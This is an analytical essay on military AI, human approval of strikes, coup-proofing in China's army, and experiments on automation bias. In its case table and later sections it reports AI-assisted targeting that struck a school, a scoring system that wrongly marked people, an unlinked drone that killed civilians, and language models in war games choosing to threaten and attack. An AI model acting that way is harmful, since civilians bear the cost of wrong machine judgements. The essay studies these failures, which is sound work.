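The AI commander has the widest authority of the four systems because it commands no real troops. Its developers built it because too few senior officers were available for large simulations. The digital chief of staff would matter more if Ageev is right that the PLA is already introducing it at battalion level.

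### Rulers who weaken their own armies

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015) and *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that fear of a coup leads some governments to adopt methods of command that make their armies worse at fighting. A ruler can usually survive a rebellion in a distant province or a lost border battle for some time, but a coup can remove him in a day. If he fears one, he has reason to prevent it first, even when a foreign enemy is also dangerous.

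The skills that win battles are useful for coups too. An able officer attracts followers, a large exercise puts armed units near the capital, and a commander who can act without orders can turn on the government before anyone notices. Talmadge therefore expects rulers who fear coups to interfere with four parts of military life. China fits the pattern only in part:

| Practice | Army built for war | Army built to prevent coups | Evidence from China |
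|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit | By loyalty, and sometimes against proven officers | Xi has removed top officers with operational experience, for uncertain reasons |
| Training | Frequent and realistic | Restricted | The navy trains against attack drones; new rules also warn of fabricated results |
| Command | Decentralised, with one clear commander | Centralised and often confused | Units have two leaders and a committee; PLA Daily urges more freedom at the front |
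| Information | Moves freely | Officers withhold or distort it | PLA Daily regularly discusses false and concealed reporting |

Talmadge expects dictators to fear coups most where political institutions are weak and where soldiers and rulers have clashed before, so her theory does not predict that every dictatorship will weaken its army. Single-party states usually have strong institutions, and she cites China's armies in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as likely examples of authoritarian forces organised for war. Those armies also had political commissars, so Party supervision alone does not make an army ineffective.

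It is less clear whether China under Xi still has the institutions that protected it. In the definition Talmadge uses, neither the party nor the army in a personalist regime can make decisions independently of the ruler. According to Lim, by August 2026 only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained of the Central Military Commission's seven members. There was no chief of the Joint Staff Department, the officer who plans operations. Lim thinks that Xi either accepts the damage to the military to secure loyalty or sees the commission as increasingly ceremonial because authority lies with him and his staff.

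This is some evidence of a move towards personal rule. Relations between soldiers and rulers have also been less peaceful than the wars of 1950 and 1962 might suggest, since the Party accused Mao Zedong's defence minister, Lin Biao, of plotting a coup in 1971. But the Party still has committees throughout the army, and Xi could fill the vacant posts at a single meeting of its Central Committee. Corruption or a dispute over military plans could explain the removals just as well as a fear of coups.

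Talmadge's theory therefore explains the PLA's supervision of its officers better than its caution about machines, since a popular general could rally followers for a coup and a drone could not. The theory also allows for change, and Talmadge notes that Stalin pushed the Soviet army towards better fighting practices once Germany had become the greatest threat to his rule. Xi might likewise give officers more freedom in a long war, but a short war could end before they learned to use it.

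### Machines that cannot mutiny

The opposite prediction is that autocrats will delegate more to machines than democracies do, because machines do not mutiny. A ruler who fears capable officers normally has to choose between a strong army and one that is unlikely to overthrow him. Software that plans well and has no political ambitions might let him have both. He would also need fewer people, and one trusted operator controlling 96 drones is easier to watch than 96 pilots.

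*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from the American research institute NBR, comes close to this argument. It suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome possible disloyalty. It also lists political risk, bias, unreliable software and a lack of trustworthy data as obstacles.

The argument is strongest for systems that stay connected to headquarters, because a leader can use them to bypass officers he distrusts. Even for a drone that loses contact, the Party could inspect the software and the limits before launch, which it cannot do with a captain's intentions. But the drone would also carry out the orders of a plotter who gained control of it. Someone planning a coup with 96 pilots has to persuade most of them, and any one could refuse or report him, whereas with a swarm he may need only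 the operator and the access codes.

Lim treats Xi's removal of experienced commanders and the PLA's investment in AI as two responses to the same distrust. The link is plausible but indirect. The PLA was writing about and buying AI before the removals of January 2026, and the United States is investing heavily in similar software for other reasons. PLA Daily's public position also contradicts the idea that machines should replace commanders, as Lim acknowledges.

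Lim's point about data is more convincing. Suppose only 70 of a brigade's 100 missile launchers work, but its officers report 90 because they fear punishment. If a plan needs 80, the software will approve it and the operation will start ten launchers short. An experienced general might discount the report because he knows how such brigades behave. The software would do so only if its developers had reliable records of past exaggeration, which frightened officers are unlikely to supply.

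The problem is smaller for software that recognises ships in satellite images, since it does not rely on officers' reports. It is worst for planning tools, which are meant to compensate for weak commanders. PLA Daily discusses poor training data and false reporting, but Lim found no article among roughly 57,000 related ones that connected the purges to the quality of military AI data. Officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

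The PLA's rules of engagement for drones are not public, but they would be the best evidence on whether its leaders trust machines more than officers. If the rules allow a swarm to choose targets after losing contact, while a captain in the same situation would have to hold fire, the leaders probably do trust machines more.

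## Why armed forces accept slower operations to keep control

While armed forces wait for a person to approve an attack, the target may escape or a missile may arrive. The eight cases differ in how much delay the armed forces accept and in who approves attacks.

| Case | What machines do | What people decide | Who decides | Cost of keeping the decision | Result under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
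| Pentagon directive | Any function that reviewers approve | Whether a weapon may select its own targets | Three senior officials at each review | Delay before development and fielding | No public record of approvals or refusals |
| Air defence | Track, classify and, in automatic modes, fire | When to use automatic mode; whether to stop a shot | Crews, within limits from higher command | Central approval of each shot can take longer than a missile's flight | In 2003, Patriot stopped at least eight Iraqi missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft |
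| Strike drones in Ukraine and Russia | Navigate and steer to the target; a few also choose it | Usually the individual target; the plan for deep strikes | Crews at the front; planners for deep strikes | Lost strikes when jamming cuts the link before a pilot marks a target | Higher hit rates with terminal guidance, by users' and makers' accounts; a Russian drone without a link killed three civilians |
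| Robot wingmen and DASH | Fly, track and time the shot; draft battle plans | Weapon release; choice of plan | Human operators; commanders | About 19 minutes for people to plan, under one for software | Missile shots at digital targets only; planning tools not ready for operations |
| Maven in the Iran war | Find and rank targets; suggest weapons | Each strike | Commanders with engagement authority | Little on the first day, when staff skipped checks | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, including a school |
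| Israel in Gaza | Score people; propose buildings | Limits on civilian deaths; score threshold; each strike | Senior commanders set the death limits; mid-ranking officers approve strikes | About 20 seconds per junior target, by officers' accounts | Staff judged 10 percent of a sample wrongly marked |
| Nuclear weapons | Detect launches, combine data, carry orders | Launch | The US president alone; several Soviet leaders together | Much of a short warning time; possible loss of weapons and leaders | Operators recognised several false alarms |
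| China | Coordinate swarms; propose plans | Officially, all command decisions | Party leaders, unit committees and commanders | Missed opportunities, according to PLA Daily | No major war since 1979 |

Machines find, track or steer in nearly all of these cases. Human control ranges from a general permission given months earlier to the approval of each shot. Air-defence crews accept the least risk from delay and nuclear forces the most, since nuclear forces may lose most of their weapons while leaders make sure an attack is real.

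The results don't show that more human approval leads to fewer mistakes. People approved the strike on the school, and a captain approved the shot that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988. The cases are also too different to rank, because nuclear command has faced only false alarms and China's arrangements haven't been tested in a recent war.

### Legal responsibility and unreliable recognition

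Armed forces need a person who can answer for each attack, if necessary in court. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes answering for an attack he authorised while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

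The need to hold someone responsible explains why Maven and the Israeli systems leave approval to a commander, and why the Pentagon's directive names the officials who must sign. It does not explain why armed forces accept the delay, because a commander can take responsibility for many attacks in advance. Aegis officers do this when they set the conditions under which their ship fires by itself. Fear of a trial is also an unlikely reason for keeping the nuclear launch decision with a president, who might not survive the war.

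Armed forces may keep approval steps that add little protection because they need a responsible person. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that as machines become more autonomous, people exercise more of their authority through design, programming and authorisation. Blame then becomes harder to assign. An officer who gives final approval provides investigators with someone to question, even if that officer had no real chance to find the mistake.

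Unreliable recognition is a better explanation for delay, especially in Ukraine, where crews say that software loses track of fast or camouflaged targets. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. This difference between settings broadly matches where armed forces have allowed machines to fire, although Patriot's fatal errors occurred in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

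Ramos's own mistake also weakens his case somewhat, since it was a human error based on several human reports. He accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions between them. His experience supports using machines to check people as much as the reverse.

Machines' poor recognition of targets does not explain why countries keep nuclear weapons under central control, because even a perfect sensor could not determine whether a country should retaliate. It also does not explain why Party committees in China supervise human officers.

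### Escalation and political control

Fear of escalation best explains the nuclear case. It also explains why a service that answers to Ukraine's president planned the attack on Russia's bomber bases, while crews at the front decide for themselves which trucks to hit. Hitting the wrong truck wastes a drone or kills somewho should not have been a target, but it rarely brings another country into the war.

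Avoiding escalation was a much weaker reason for central control in Gaza, where Israeli commanders had already decided on a large war and delegated approvals to fight it faster. It is also a weak reason when defending a ship against missiles, because failing to fire may be more dangerous than firing. Central control prevents only the escalation that leaders don't want, since a president who wants to widen a war can order it through the same chain of command.

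Political control is the most convincing explanation for why China accepts slower operations, since the Party supervises its officers partly to protect its own survival. The US government shows a milder form of this concern when it insists that a supplier such as Anthropic must not set limits that the chain of command cannot lift. In both countries, the dispute is over who should decide, so a faster or more accurate machine would not settle it.

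Rulers' fear of coups does not explain central control over individual weapons well. A ruler who distrusts his officers might prefer an obedient drone to a capable captain. The US Air Force took over Patriot's engagement authority in 2003 after a Patriot battery shot down an American jet, and that decision can be explained without any fear of a coup.

### Enemy deception and institutional habit

An enemy who learns what the software looks for can build decoys, hide the features it recognises or corrupt its data. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, argues that whenever AI becomes good at a military task, a clever opponent will try to change the problem it has to solve. A program trained on tanks in open fields might miss tanks parked inside barns, whereas a person might wonder why fresh tracks lead to the door.

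In Ukraine, however, enemy jamming also encourages autonomy by making it harder for crews to look at targets themselves. Decoys have the opposite effect because they give crews a reason to look. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the enemy is better at fooling cameras or blocking radios. People can also be deceived, and the mistake at Minab happened without an enemy causing it.

Habit may account for some of the remaining delay. A RUSI paper on trust in AI observes that armed forces still have much the same structure as the professional armies that followed Napoleon, and argues that too many people do work that technology could do better and faster. Habit could explain why the US Army kept people at Patriot's controls for decades without training them properly to question the computer.

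But armed forces have dropped established procedures quickly when they felt threatened. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War despite earlier instructions to avoid it, and within hours of the 7 October attack, Israel lowered the rank needed to approve risky strikes. Habit is also difficult to test as an explanation, because a slow approval process looks the same whether officers value it or have never changed it. Comparing two units with the same weapon and threat but different traditions would be a better test than these cases.

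### Prediction and judgement

Better software could fix poor recognition, but it would not settle how much risk to accept or who should decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay explain this by dividing a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from what is available, as when software estimates that a shape under some trees is a howitzer. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth, for instance how much risk to a nearby family a commander should accept to destroy the gun.

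One argument, borrowed from economics, is that as prediction gets easier, armed forces make more predictions and need more judgement to use them. In the same way, people buy more bread when its price falls and want more butter to go with it. If software finds 100 possible targets a day where analysts used to find two, someone has to decide which of the 100 matter and what the force may risk to hit them.

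The effect on command depends on whether people can make these judgements beforehand. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, a developer can write the treatment into the software if a diagnosis has one clear treatment, but a doctor has to consider each case of diabetes or depression because treatment varies with the patient. Similarly, a commander who can state exactly when to fire can make one decision that governs thousands of attacks, which encourages leaders to concentrate decisions at the top. Where circumstances vary too much for that, people throughout the force have to judge for themselves.

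Israel's limits on civilian deaths show how deciding by a fixed rule can go wrong. The rule was easy to write, but the houses and the men in them differed too much for one rule to work well.

Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the quality of the data with the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky and can cause targeting errors |
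| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Minab belongs in the top right of this table. Everyone involved would have agreed that a primary school was not a target, but the data on the site was old. A nuclear alarm belongs in the bottom right, because the evidence is thin and the choice is terrible. Patriot's designers expected conditions closer to the top left, but in Iraq the system had poor information about the many friendly aircraft in the sky.

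Their 2020 essay predates language models that can give fluent advice about aims. The models in Payne's nuclear war games chose when to threaten and when to attack, so software can now produce something that looks like judgement. A government would still have to decide whether it wanted the outcome the model recommended. The argument is stronger as a claim about who must choose the aims than about what software can write.

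Armed forces will not necessarily need more people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven and 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fewer people may be making judgements that each affect many more strikes. The summary of *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) also warns that war may not provide the good data and clear judgement that AI requires.

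### When a slower check is worth it

The decision to strike depends on both prediction and judgement. If sensors make 100 fleeting detections and 10 are mistakes, a force that strikes all of them makes 90 correct strikes and 10 wrong ones.

Suppose a person checks each detection before the force strikes. During the delay, 30 percent of the detected objects escape, leaving 63 of the 90 valid targets and 7 of the 10 mistakes. If the person stops 80 percent of the remaining mistakes and never rejects a valid target, the force makes 63 correct strikes and 1.4 wrong ones on average. The check prevents 8.6 wrong strikes but also 27 correct ones. It is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 27 ÷ 8.6, or about 3.1, times as much harm as a correct strike does good.

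The answer depends on how good the check is and on the type of target. These numbers are invented. The last column gives the harm of a wrong strike relative to the value of a correct one.

| Situation | Lost to delay | Mistakes stopped | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | The check pays if a wrong strike costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 90 | 10 | – |
| Careful check | 30% | 80% | 63 | 1.4 | 3.1 times |
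| Poor check | 30% | 20% | 63 | 5.6 | 6.1 times |
| Careful check of very fast targets | 90% | 80% | 9 | 0.2 | 8.3 times |
| Careful check of fixed targets | 0% | 80% | 90 | 2 | Nothing, apart from staff time |

If the wrong target is a plywood decoy, a mistake wastes one cheap drone. That drone may be worth less than a correct strike, so it makes sense to skip the check. Most commanders would put the harm of hitting a house full of people far above 3.1 times the value of hitting one junior fighter, so they should keep the check and accept losing some valid targets.

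When a wrong strike would do even more harm, a careful check is not enough. With 63 correct strikes and 1.4 wrong ones, the strikes do more harm than good overall if a wrong one does more than 45 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The force then needs better evidence or should not strike. A mistaken nuclear launch would far exceed that threshold, which helps explain why Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions on their own soil before launching.

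The example also shows why high stakes do not always lead to more human control. Stopping a missile aimed at a crowded ship can save many lives, but only if the shot is fired in time. The school at Minab, by contrast, was a fixed site, so checking it would have taken little more than staff time.

A person may also reject valid targets. If the careful checker in the second row rejected 10 percent of them, the force would make only 56.7 correct strikes, and the check would be worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong strike were more than about 3.9 times the value of a correct one, rather than 3.1 times. Estimating these percentages is a matter of prediction, but deciding whether a dead family counts for three times the value of a destroyed launcher, or 300 times, takes judgement that targeting data can't supply.

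### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Whether a check is careful or poor depends on how people treat advice from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

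People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 percent among people with some knowledge and experience of AI, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these rates don't measure error.

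Participants who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answer in 18 percent of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had identified none correctly. Teaching officers how an algorithm works may therefore help less if they can't recognise the target themselves.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to know the answer, wrong AI advice misled the cadets in 8.3 percent of cases and the comparison group in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

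This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later, and did much better in the practice rounds (77 percent correct against 52 percent). The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, so skill at this task probably isn't the whole explanation. Cadets taking a 12-minute survey also don't face the fatigue or fear that an officer does in combat.

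Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure may be misleading. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Rejecting correct information is still a real danger, and they cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew overrode correct data from its Aegis system before shooting down an Iranian airliner.

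Participants in both experiments identified the aircraft before they saw any advice, which probably made them look better than they would in a targeting cell. An officer who opens Maven sees a site already labeled, with a recommendation, and may never form an independent opinion. Asking the officer to classify a recent image before showing the software's answer could help, though it would take longer.

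*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified threats in simulations and then received random feedback from a robot, which lowered their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were less willing to reverse their decision after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying an enemy. That caution may protect some civilians, but it would not help if the software supplied the wrong label before anyone had looked.

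In *Robots in the moral loop*, a separate field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may not notice how much advice influences them, so these answers are weaker evidence than measured changes in behaviour. Someone can also distrust a machine's ethics and still accept its description of a building, and at Minab the description was enough to cause the disaster.

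Better training cannot fix a procedure that requires officers to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues make this point about standing orders in general. They also think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Abraham's sources say the officers did have only seconds, but both accounts place much of the responsibility above the officer at the screen. To have real control, that officer needs evidence the software did not supply, enough time to use it, and permission to refuse.

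### What officers and the public want

Officers seem to want more than speed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior posts. The experiment varied several features of a hypothetical system to see which ones affected the officers' choices (a conjoint design). In *Trust but verify* (Brookings, 2024), Lushenko reported that service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside machines against a major rival, and that their trust depended on a system's technical features, its perceived effectiveness and the rules for overseeing it.

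Oversight slows operations, but it may make up for some of that delay if it makes officers more willing to use a system. If officers don't trust a fast tool, they will leave it unused or repeat its work by hand. A force that takes time to test and supervise the tool may use it more.

The West Point cadets were similarly cautious. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, while the comparison group agreed by a margin of about 27 points. Yet the cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, so their caution doesn't reflect a general dislike of the technology.

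The public is fairly permissive about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in January 2026 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

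In every country surveyed, people gave the lowest rating to the system that killed without human intervention, below AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes. But its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect stronger moral opposition to an offensive one.

People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but this objection was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses. Believing that AI benefits society predicted that support far better. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country would need such a powerful technology if its rivals had it.

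Public opinion therefore gives governments a reason to promise that people will decide when to kill, but much less reason to slow down systems like Maven, which recommend targets for a person to approve. Chinese respondents also rated the fully autonomous weapon lowest, so the pattern is not limited to democracies. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support lay between countries, so national attitudes poorly explain the large differences between countries' command systems.

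### Forces that are removing the delay

Armed forces may no longer accept slower operations to keep control. Maven, the Pentagon's counter-drone memo and its new targeting doctrine all favour speed, as do Ukraine's test of drones without pilots and PLA Daily's calls for more freedom at the front.

The objection is strong at the tactical level but much weaker for nuclear weapons, where governments have recently added promises of human control. Even at the tactical level, a force can speed up preparation and still require a commander's approval. Much of the time that Maven saves comes from gathering information and preparing lists, and a commander still approves the strike.

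Faster preparation could make human checks more worthwhile. If software shortened the delay in the example so that only 10 percent of the targets escaped instead of 30 percent, a careful check would leave 81 correct strikes and 1.8 wrong ones. The check would be worthwhile if a wrong strike did at least about 1.1 times as much harm as a correct strike did good. But if the force saved the time by checking less, and people caught only 20 percent of the mistakes, it would make 7.2 wrong strikes.

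Annett and Giordano describe how an armed force could give up much of its control without any change in the rules, even if commanders still approved every strike. Operators keep the authority to decide, but faster operations leave them less time to think. As the system performs well, people question it less. Commanders may also skip the continuous testing that would show whether the system's results still match events on the ground.

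### Networks and leaders who meddle in tactics

Even when people keep control of decisions, the wrong people may make them. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that modern networks will end mission command. Satellite links and live video let a distant leader watch a single squad, so distance no longer forces commanders to delegate.

Simonetti and Tripodi compare the older kind of commander to a coach and the newer kind to a chess player who moves every piece. The newer kind may bypass the headquarters that would normally plan the campaign and the staff who might object to a bad idea. Subordinates who expect orders from above may stop using their initiative. Leaders with fast, precise weapons might also start preventive wars, "not because they must but because they can".

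The argument that networks let leaders meddle in operations rests mostly on history and doctrine, so it is better evidence that leaders can meddle than of how often they do. In 2003, requiring central permission for every shot left Patriot air-defense batteries unable to do their job. There is no public example of a president using Maven to direct an individual strike. Leaders are more likely to meddle when strikes are few, politically important and visible on a reliable video link.

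Leaders can also centralise tactics without watching any video, by setting the score at which a person becomes a target or the number of bystanders a strike may kill. These settings influence every later attack through the software and the rules around it. Choosing them takes leaders little time and causes no delay, so it could be more tempting than directing a platoon by radio. It also makes their responsibility easier to overlook.

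Sending a decision to a more senior person helps only if that person can improve it. Suppose a captain's careful check in the example leaves 63 correct strikes and 1.4 wrong ones. Referring each target to a general doubles the losses from delay to 60 percent, and the general notices nothing that the captain missed. The force then makes 36 correct strikes and 0.8 wrong ones, giving up 27 correct strikes to prevent 0.6 wrong ones. That is justified only if a wrong strike does at least 45 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At that ratio, the force would do just as well not to strike at all. The general's approval is worth the delay if he knows something the captain doesn't, such as that the two governments are about to announce a ceasefire.
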